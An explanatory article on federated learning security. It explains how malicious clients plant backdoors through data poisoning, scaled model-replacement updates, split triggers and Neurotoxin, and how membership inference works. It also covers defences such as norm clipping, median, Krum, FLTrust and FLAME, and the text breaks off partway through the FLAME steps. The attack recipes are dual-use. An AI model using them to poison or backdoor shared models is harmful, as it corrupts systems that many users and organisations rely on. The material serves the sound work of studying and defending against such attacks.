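# Backdoor and membership-inference attacks in federated learning, and the conflict between robust aggregation and privacy

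## What is federated learning, and who can attack it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model for another round of training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for use with the photographs and typed text on people's phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, reported that Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards used the method and that applications in medical records, drug discovery and reinsurance were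 in development.

Keeping the data with the clients removes one risk but leaves two others. A client can send a harmful update, and others can't easily check how it was produced because they don't see the client's data or training. The server can also search the updates for traces of the clients' data. Researchers have remedies for both problems, but the remedies interfere with each other.

### One round of training

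Training runs in rounds, and each round has the same five steps.

1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each chosen client the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, batch by batch, shifts the model's weights in the direction that lowers the error, going through the whole dataset one or more times.
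4. The clients send their updates to the server, which may drop stragglers once enough have arrived.
5. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the global model, and the next round begins.

Avent and colleagues reported that, as of 2019, training a model for a phone application typically took 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices taking part in each round out of a population of at least a million.

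The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it as

$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right)$$

Each model is a list of numbers, called its weights. $G^{t}$ is the global model that the server sends out in round $t$, and $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ has after training on its own data, so $L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}$ is that client's update. The sum is over the $m$ clients in the round, and $n$ is the total number of clients. The global learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the model moves in one round. If $\eta = n/m$, the factor in front of the sum becomes $1/m$, and the new global model is the average of the $m$ local models.

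Suppose a million phones take part and each round uses a thousand of them. With $\eta = 1{,}000$, the server multiplies each update by one-thousandth before adding it to the model. With $\eta = 1$, the factor would be one-millionth, and a round would hardly change the model. An attacker who knows or guesses this factor can scale up a malicious update to cancel it, which is the idea behind model replacement.

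McMahan and colleagues weight the average by each client's amount of data, so a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. To test whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks makes sense, they also trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images each. When the networks started from different random weights, their average was a bad model. When both started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the same $G^{t}$.

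### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

Cross-device training runs on phones or similar devices, while cross-silo training runs on organisations such as hospitals or banks. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the scale at up to millions of clients for cross-device training and usually fewer than a hundred for cross-silo training. The difference matters for security. A phone will probably take part in a training run at most once, and the server generally keeps no record of which phone it is, whereas a hospital has a known identity and usually takes part in every round. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous effect among organisations.

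In both settings the clients' data are non-IID, meaning that different clients' datasets follow different distributions. For example, people write the same words in different handwriting, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and zoos, and two people can attach opposite sentiments to the same sentence. Some clients also have far more data than others.

Honest clients' updates point in different directions because each client lowers the error on its own data, and what lowers the error for a children's hospital may raise it for a geriatric clinic. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, treat this divergence between clients as one of the two main factors that slow or destabilise federated training, along with random noise within each client's own training. The divergence also makes attacks harder to spot, since an update that looks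 odd may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

Laboratory experiments reproduce this unevenness only roughly. Most split a standard image collection so that each client gets an uneven share of the labels, sometimes just two of ten. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, is so easy and balanced that results on it can look more general than they are.

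### What each attacker can see and do

In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a malicious client controls its own training data and training procedure, can alter the weights of its trained model before uploading it, and can change tactics from round to round. It also receives the global model in every round it joins. It does not control the averaging or how honest clients train. Researchers call an attack data poisoning if the attacker can tamper only with a client's data and must let the normal software run, and model poisoning if the attacker can write the update directly. Data poisoning gives the attacker strictly fewer options.

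Clients can also collude, either within one round or by passing information to clients that take part later. One person who registers many fake clients gets the same advantage.

The server can also be an attacker, and it receives every message in every round. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from those messages. A malicious server also departs from the protocol, for example by sending altered models to chosen clients. Either may have help from some of the clients, which can undo protections that hold against the server alone. For example, a server that knows the sum of a hundred clients' updates and controls ninety-nine of those clients can find the last update by subtraction. A privacy claim therefore means little unless it states how many clients may be working with the server.

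Other parties see less. An honest-but-curious client sees the global model in the rounds it joins, but not the other clients' updates. A member of the public may only be able to query the finished model. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that insiders in a federated system see more than the usual attacker on a centrally trained model, who sees only the finished model. A federated insider can compare how successive versions of the model treat a given record.

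### Backdoors and membership inference

A malicious client can attack in two ways. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or stops training from converging. A backdoor attack leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs and changes its behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger, a feature the attacker chooses. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then classifies any picture of a green car with that mark as a bird. The trigger can also occur naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a classifier mislabel all purple cars, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the picture.

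Measuring the model's accuracy reveals an untargeted attack, but it reveals a backdoor only if the test data happen to contain the trigger. This makes backdoors harder to deal with for a server that cannot see the clients' data.

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A referee trains a model on a random dataset, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say which kind of record it was given.

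The attacker in this game already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training data. How much that reveals depends on the dataset. If hospitals train a model on a registry of cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis, but if they train on every resident of a city, it reveals almost nothing. In a federated system, a server that sees separate updates may also be able to tell which hospital the patient attended. Carlini and colleagues note that membership inference is also a building block for worse attacks. An attacker who tries to extract training data from a model can generate many candidates and use a membership test to pick out the real ones.

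Federated training does not prevent this by itself, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to their original proposal. If a simple text model has one weight per word and a client uploads its gradient (the direction in which its data push the weights), the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user has typed.

### How to measure an attack

Researchers report two numbers for a backdoor attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it should stay close to what it would have been without the attack, or the server will detect the attack. The results also depend on when researchers measure them, because later rounds of honest training can erase a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for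 even one round, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even if someone patches it later.

The older measure of membership inference is balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the test records are members and half are not, so guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues argue convincingly that this measure is misleading. In their example, attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time on anybody. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but attack B is useless, while attack A seriously breaches the privacy of the people it identifies.

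They found the same problem in a real attack, which labels a record as a member when the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 60% by recognising non-members. Of the 1% of records it ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members.

They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of members the attack flags when its threshold is strict enough to flag only, for example, 0.1% of non-members. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a true-positive rate of 4% at that threshold means the attack flags 40 members and one non-member, which is accurate enough to be useful to a blackmailer or an insurer. The attack with 60% balanced accuracy had a true-positive rate of 0% at that threshold.

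*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure as now standard, but the usual way of computing it can understate or overstate the risk. Averaging over many records hides the people most at risk. Aerni and colleagues (2024) found that the rate could reach 99.9% for a single record while the average was 4%, both at a 0.1% false positive rate. The way evaluators choose training data can exaggerate the risk. To see what difference a record makes, they train many "shadow" models with and without it, usually drawing all the training sets from one fixed pool, which makes the models too similar. If each model uses half the pool, the measured variance is roughly half its true value, and the record looks easier to detect than it is. A published rate is therefore better evidence that an attack works than of how exposed any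 one person is.

### Three defences and their conflict

Robust aggregation replaces plain averaging with a rule that limits how much a minority of malicious clients can change the result. For each weight, the server might take the median of the updates or discard the extreme values before averaging (the trimmed mean). Norm clipping is a milder measure that shrinks any update longer than a set bound to that length.

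Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the common version, each client adds random-looking masks to its update. The masks cancel in the sum, so the server can still compute the average that federated averaging needs.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the output of a computation, however they go about it. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit of data, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

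$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that one unit can change the probability of an output less. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and nearly 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$, with $\delta$ as a small allowance for exceptions. If $S$ is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member", the inequality caps the attacker's true-positive rate at $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can be at most about 0.27%, plus $\delta$.

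The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit of data it protects. Record-level privacy protects one record, such as one patient's file in a hospital's dataset. Client-level privacy protects everything one client holds. This is a stronger guarantee and the natural one for phones, where each client may hold thousands of one person's messages. In central differential privacy, the server adds noise after combining the updates, so the clients have to trust the server. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update and doesn't need to trust anyone, but the combined noise is much larger and usually makes the model less accurate.

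Robust aggregation conflicts with privacy because the server needs individual updates to take a median or discard suspicious ones, and those updates are also the best material for membership inference. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it can't recognise a malicious update or trace it to a client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that this makes their backdoor attack easier. Avent and colleagues add that many robust rules are non-linear, whereas secure aggregation was designed for sums. Differential privacy doesn't require the server to see individual updates, and clipping and noise weaken malicious updates along with honest ones, but the noise reduces accuracy. Non-IID data make these problems worse. Knowing more about each client's data would help the server distinguish an attacker from an honest hospital with unusual patients, but clients joined a federated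 system to avoid revealing their data.

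## How does a malicious client insert a backdoor?

A client can try to insert a backdoor by poisoning its own data, without changing the training software. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify cars with racing stripes as birds. The attacker adds photographs of striped cars labelled "bird" to the client's dataset and keeps enough correctly labelled pictures for the model to learn the difference. The client then trains as usual, which puts the backdoor in its local model, and uploads its update as the other clients do.

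Poisoning the training data is usually a weak attack on its own. The server averages the malicious update with many honest ones, so only a small part of the change reaches the global model. In later rounds, honest clients train on data without the false labels, and their updates erase most of what got through. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attacker's clients had to take part often, and that even then the backdoor built up very slowly. Without averaging, the same poisoned data inserts the backdoor immediately, as happens in an older kind of distributed training where the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model.

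### Model replacement

Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, cancels the averaging by scaling up the malicious update beforehand. Suppose the attacker is client $m$ and has trained a model $X$ that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the next global model to be $X$, so it puts $X$ on the left of the averaging formula:

$$X = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right)$$

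Solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$L_m^{t+1} - G^{t} = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^{t}\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right) \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^{t}\right)$$

The attacker subtracts the model it received from the model it wants, and multiplies the difference by $n/\eta$. It can't see the honest updates that are summed with its own, but it can ignore them close to convergence. By then the model has learned the patterns that all the clients share, so each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. These updates point in different directions and nearly cancel.

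The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. If the attacker leaves out the honest sum, the new global model is $X$ plus the step the honest clients would have caused anyway. Early in training that step is large and can carry the model away from the backdoor, but later it is small.

In an example with a single parameter, ten clients take part in a round and the server takes a plain average, so $n/\eta = 10$. The parameter is at 1.0 and training has converged, so the nine honest clients each send an update of 0. The attacker wants to move the parameter to 3.0, a change of 2. An update of 2 would average out to 0.2 and move the parameter only to 1.2, so the attacker sends 20 instead. The average is then $(9 \times 0 + 20)/10 = 2$, and the parameter moves to 3.0.

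An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the scaling factor from round to round and check how well the backdoor works in the next global model. The factor doesn't need to be exact. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, factors smaller than $n/\eta$ still produced a high attack success rate, and larger ones did not ruin main-task accuracy.

### What one client achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on image classification and word prediction in a paper that they released in 2018 and published in 2020.

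The image-classification experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars (of which CIFAR-10 has only 30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). The researchers kept three pictures of each kind for testing and gave the rest to the attacker.

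The word-prediction experiment used 83,293 Reddit users as clients, averaging 247 posts each, and drew 100 of them per round. The attacker chose the beginning of a sentence and the word the model should suggest next, for example "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". In both tasks $n/\eta$ was about 100, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100.

A single malicious client, attacking in one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. Poisoned data alone, also from one client in one round, did not introduce the backdoor at all. The researchers tested the image backdoors narrowly, on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs per backdoor. The word-prediction result doesn't have this weakness, and in that task the attacker could insert ten backdoors with a single update. Each worked at least 90% of the time,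 and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also let the attacker control a fixed share of all the clients and measured the average success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. On Reddit, according to the paper's introduction, an attacker with 8 of the 80,000 clients reached a 50% success rate, whereas data poisoning needed 400. The results section instead gives the shares as 0.01% and 2.5%, which would be 8 and 2,000 clients, so the advantage was either 50-fold or 250-fold. The server drew 100 clients per round, so it would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds.

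After the attack, the success rate fell gradually as honest training continued, faster for some backdoors than others. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, perhaps because honest clients have more pictures that resemble green cars. Backdoors with a common opening, such as "like driving", or an uncommon final word, such as "Jeep", tended to fade sooner, but even a backdoor with both stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. In a training run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon faded, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

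A scaled-up update stands out if the server can inspect individual updates, as an update of 20 would among nine zeros. To hide it, the attacker can add a penalty to its training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. The penalty grows as the model departs from what the server is likely to treat as normal, so training balances a strong backdoor against an ordinary appearance. Non-IID data make the malicious update easier to hide because honest updates already vary widely. The choice of backdoor also affects the size of the update. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker needed an update of length 53, compared with 37 for the more common word "amazing" and 90 for the rare "palatable".

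### Natural triggers and pixel patterns

The car and sentence backdoors have semantic triggers, which are features of the scene or text itself, such as a car's colour or a sentence's opening words. An attacker can instead add a pixel pattern to the digital image as the trigger.

A pixel pattern is a less useful trigger than a semantic feature because the attacker has to alter each image before it reaches the model. Someone with that much access may not need a backdoor, since small calculated changes to the pixels can make even a model without one misclassify an image. A semantic trigger works on images the attacker hasn't altered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. A backdoor would cause this mistake in every car that uses the model, whereas an attacker without one would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards.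 An attacker who wants more control over when the backdoor activates can choose a feature that doesn't occur naturally, such as a special hat that only the attacker owns.

Model replacement can also insert backdoors triggered by pixel patterns. In the 2018 experiments, this took many more clean training images, about 20,000, because otherwise the model labelled most pictures as birds. Data poisoning alone had a 10% success rate, no better than chance with ten classes.

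In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) point out that most later studies of federated backdoors still used artificial patches, and they test natural triggers instead. Eight clients, two of them malicious, trained a model to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The researchers used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to some of the faces in the malicious clients' data, and labelled those pictures "black hair". Their attack also trained the model to keep the plain and edited versions of a face apart in its internal representation, and penalised large departures from the global model. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was 81% for one network architecture and 92% for another. It was 100% on traffic signs, where the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign.

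Ordinary training on poisoned data, without any scaling, did almost as well in these tests, at 77%, 92% and 97%. These results differ from those of 2018 because the attackers were far more numerous. A quarter of the clients were malicious and all of them took part in every round, so averaging diluted the malicious change only fourfold, and honest clients never had a round to themselves in which to erase it. Two dishonest members of an eight-member consortium could do this, but an attacker with a handful of phones among millions could not. The more elaborate attack was clearly better only against some defences. On the hair-colour task, when the server used Multi-Krum, which averages only updates that lie close to one another, the elaborate attack reached 84.5% on the first architecture, against 52.1% for ordinary poisoning.

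### Splitting the trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can also divide the trigger among them. *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cuts a pixel pattern into four pieces. Each malicious client adds only its own piece to its training pictures, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern against the finished model. In the paper's experiments, the whole pattern worked better than any single piece, even though no client had trained on it.

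Xie and colleagues' best-known comparison used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Four attackers, each with one piece of the trigger, sent scaled-up updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. In the comparison run, a single attacker with the full trigger sent one scaled-up update in round 18. After 50 rounds, the split backdoor still worked 89% of the time, while the single attacker's success rate had dropped to 21%. They concluded that splitting makes a backdoor stronger and more persistent, and many later attacks built on the idea.

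However, the two attacks differed in the number of malicious updates as well as in whether the trigger was split. Xie and colleagues matched the number of altered pixels, but the split attack used four malicious updates and the full-trigger attack used only one. In their review *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) examined nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a full trigger from the same number of attackers. They then ran that comparison in 875 training runs.

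In a supplementary test, which they added after their main experiments, they recreated the schedule of Xie and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with attackers sending scaled-up updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. All the attacks succeeded at first, with rates of 90% to 98%. The differences appeared after 100 further rounds of honest training:

| Attack | Success rate after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|
| One attacker, full trigger, one update | baseline |
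| Four attackers, one piece each | 8.5 points above the baseline |
| Four attackers, full trigger | 22.8 points above the baseline |
| One attacker, full trigger, four updates | within 6.1 points of four attackers with the full trigger |

Four attackers who split the trigger beat a single attacker, as Xie and colleagues reported. Their advantage comes from sending four malicious updates. Four attackers who all use the full trigger do slightly better than four who split it, and one attacker who sends four updates comes close to the full-trigger group.

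The main experiments, which did not use scaling, gave similar results. Most used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. When both attacks were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Without equal tuning, the split trigger's success rate could be more than 50 points lower on small networks, which often failed to learn it unless the attackers trained for longer.

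Whether splitting the trigger helps depends on where the pieces are. Xie and colleagues placed theirs a few pixels apart in one corner of the image. Lian and colleagues tested that layout on CIFAR-10 and found that the split trigger was 9.6 points worse than the full one after 100 honest rounds. When they moved the pieces to the four corners, the split trigger was 16.6 points better. The result held on a second architecture and on a set of traffic signs, though the gain there was small. They added these tests after seeing their main results, and each setting had only five runs. Moving the pieces changed both their positions and the distances between them, so the reason for the gain is unclear.

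Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. Lian and colleagues found that in models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the full pattern, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. They found no model that had learned to respond only when all the pieces were present. The attacker has in effect inserted several backdoors, and a defender who tests only the full pattern won't learn whether the individual pieces still work. None of the fifteen attack and defence papers that Lian and colleagues checked had tested the pieces individually.

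### Making the backdoor last

A backdoor that disappears before training ends is of little use against the finished model. In the one-parameter example, it can disappear in a single round. Suppose the attacker has moved the parameter to 3.0 and left. If the honest clients' data still favour 1.0, ten of them each send an update of −2 in the next round, which returns the parameter to 1.0. But a real model has millions of weights, and honest training barely changes many of them. A backdoor stored in those weights is more likely to survive.

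This can happen without any effort by the attacker. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit model, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and each client changed only the weights for words in its own posts. If the trigger sentence was rare, few other clients changed the weights that held the backdoor.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) makes a backdoor less likely to be overwritten by avoiding the weights that honest clients change most. A small number of weights usually account for most of the change that honest clients make in a round. The attacker finds the weights that changed most in the global model during the previous round, assumes that the next round will be similar, and trains the backdoor without changing those weights. This adds one line of code to an existing attack, but the attacker can't exclude too many weights, because a backdoor limited to a few unimportant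 ones is hard to train.

Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's durability by its lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker's last update in which the backdoor still works more than half the time. In one test on Reddit word prediction, the ordinary attack had a lifespan of 11 rounds and stopped working altogether after 24. With Neurotoxin, the lifespan was 67 rounds, and the backdoor still worked occasionally after 170. Across ten language and image tasks, Neurotoxin lengthened the lifespan two to five times in most cases. The server used norm clipping throughout, so the attacker could not rely on sending an enormous update.

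Neurotoxin helped most with triggers made of common words, whose backdoors honest clients would otherwise overwrite soonest. When Zhang and colleagues shortened a trigger from three words to one, the lifespan of the ordinary attack fell from 78 rounds to 32, while that of Neurotoxin stayed at about 122. A one-word trigger is also more dangerous, because many more users will type it. In a larger test with 100 clients per round, the attacker supplied 150 of 300,000 updates. The Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary attack.

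The network's architecture may also matter. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that networks passing information along several parallel paths retain one kind of multi-scale trigger better than other networks do.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to other attacks. Lian and colleagues found that twelve of their nineteen studies reported no measurements after the attackers had left, so those success rates show only how well a backdoor works while attackers keep reinforcing it. They also tested their own adaptation of Neurotoxin with a single attacker. It did worse than the ordinary attack, but they caution that it may not perform as well as a carefully tuned original.

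## How does robust aggregation limit malicious updates?

Model replacement works because federated averaging adds up whatever the clients send. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates in a fixed weighted sum, a single client can make the result equal any vector it likes, whatever the weights. The algebra is the same as in model replacement. A robust rule therefore has to change the updates before adding them, or replace the sum with something else. Several of the best-known rules come from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" participant may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

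Let $u_i$ be client $i$'s update, $n$ the number of updates in the round, and $f$ the number that come from malicious clients.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens long updates and leaves short ones alone. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Given a bound $S$, the server replaces each update by

$$\bar{u}_i = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

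and averages the results. The update keeps its direction.

In the one-parameter example, nine honest clients send 0 and the attacker sends 20, which moves the average by 2. With a bound of $S = 2$, the server cuts the attacker's update to 2, so the average moves by only 0.2 and the parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 instead of 3.0. In general, $f$ malicious clients out of $n$ can contribute at most $fS/n$ to the average in a round.

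An attacker can repeat the attack in later rounds, though, and the total effect depends on whether the honest clients' updates counteract it. If their data favour 1.0, each of them sends −0.2 once the parameter is at 1.2, and the attacker can never push it past about 1.22. But if the parameter matters only for inputs with the trigger, the honest clients' data do not correct it, and ten rounds of 0.2 move it from 1.0 to 3.0.

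The server also has to choose $S$. A high bound lets larger malicious updates through, while a low one shortens honest updates and slows training. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) measured honest updates on three datasets and found that they get shorter as training goes on. A fixed bound that suits the early rounds is therefore too loose in the later ones, when newly inserted backdoors tend to last longest.

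### Median and trimmed mean

The server can also combine the updates one weight at a time. For each weight $k$, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients:

$$g_k = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,k}, \ldots, u_{n,k})$$

The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest share $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

where $U_k$ is the set of values left after trimming. In the example, the median of nine zeros and a 20 is 0. Dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging also gives 0, so neither rule lets the attacker move the parameter.

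Both rules need an honest majority. The trimmed mean also needs a $\beta$ at least as large as the malicious share of clients, so the server has to guess an upper limit on that share, and a guess that is too high makes the guarantee weaker. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules for clients whose data are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose each client has $N$ examples, a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, and the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. With the trimmed mean, the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is then of the order of

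$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The first term comes from the malicious clients and the second from the finite amount of data. The median adds a third term, $1/N$, but it requires a milder assumption about extreme values and no guess at $\alpha$. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, so even the best rule leaves some malicious influence.

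The formula leaves out the number of weights, $d$, which matters for neural networks. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption, which limits only the variance of the honest updates in any direction. The error of the median and the trimmed mean then grows with $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, whereas the error of the best known estimators grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$. For a model with a million weights, the two rates differ by a factor of a thousand. An attacker can shift every weight slightly, staying inside the honest clients' range on each one, and still produce a large total shift.

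In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each weight. It then shifts its own value from the mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation, chosen so that the median moves too (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*).

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one complete update and discards the rest. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

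$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update. In the example, $n = 10$ and $f = 1$, so each update has seven neighbours. An honest update scores 0 and the attacker's scores $7 \times 20^2 = 2{,}800$, so Krum rejects the attacker's update.

Two colluding clients can defeat a rule that chooses the update with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight honest clients send 0, one attacker sends 90 and a second sends 10. The second attacker's update equals the average of all ten. Its summed squared distance is $8 \times 10^2 + 80^2 = 7{,}200$, against $10^2 + 90^2 = 8{,}200$ for an honest client, so the server would choose the malicious update of 10. Krum with $f = 2$ counts only the six nearest neighbours, which leaves the update of 90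 out of the other clients' scores. The honest clients then score 0 and the second attacker 600, so the server chooses an honest update.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction if $2f + 2 < n$, the honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, and those updates lie close together compared with the gradient's length. For $n = 10$ and $f = 1$, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length.

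That last condition fails near convergence, when the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise in the clients' updates remains. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training will reach a region where the gradient is small. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that, inside that region, malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice of update. Model replacement works best late in training, when Krum's guarantee no longer applies.

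Krum also discards every client's update but one, so practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates. Theoretical guarantees for Multi-Krum came later than Krum's. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains one for a slightly altered version. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with error bounds never worse than Krum's.

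### Comparison with a trusted update

Except for clipping, these rules define normal behaviour by what most clients do. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a reference update, $g_0$, that the server computes itself. The server collects a small, clean "root" dataset, which can have as few as 100 examples, and trains on it every round as a client would to produce $g_0$. It then takes three steps.

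1. It gives each client a trust score, $T_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $u_i$ and $g_0$. An update at a right angle to the reference, or pointing away from it, gets a score of zero.
2. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$. Unlike norm clipping, this lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust:

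$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert} \, u_i$$

An attacker can still introduce part of a backdoor by combining it with a useful update. Suppose nine honest updates point exactly along $g_0$, and the backdoor requires movement at a right angle to it. An update pointing only in the backdoor direction gets no weight. One that points halfway between the two directions has a trust score of 0.71 and moves the global model towards the backdoor by about a twentieth of the length of $g_0$. That is the most a single attacker among ten can achieve in one round, but the attacker can repeat this in later rounds.

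FLTrust does not need an honest majority, and Cao and colleagues prove a bound on its error for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and that the root data and all the clients' data come from the same distribution. The bound is loose for large models because one of its terms grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples. With a million weights and 100 root examples, this square root is 100.

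The practical difficulty is getting suitable root data, the clean dataset held by the server. The server's operator can hire people to label examples without using any client's data, and Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard for this purpose. The objection in *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) that a clean dataset on the server contradicts the purpose of federated learning therefore seems too strong. But the root data must resemble the clients' data, which is hard to arrange for rare diseases or for text that employees would never type. A client whose data differ from the root data loses influence even if it is honest.

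### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME, a defence by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, combines a filter with clipping and noise. Each round has four steps after the clients send in their models.

1. The server computes the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle, between every pair of local models. Scaling a vector up doesn't change its angle, so an attacker can't hide from this step by changing length alone.
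2. A clustering algorithm looks for one dense group containing more than half the clients. The server discards every model outside it.
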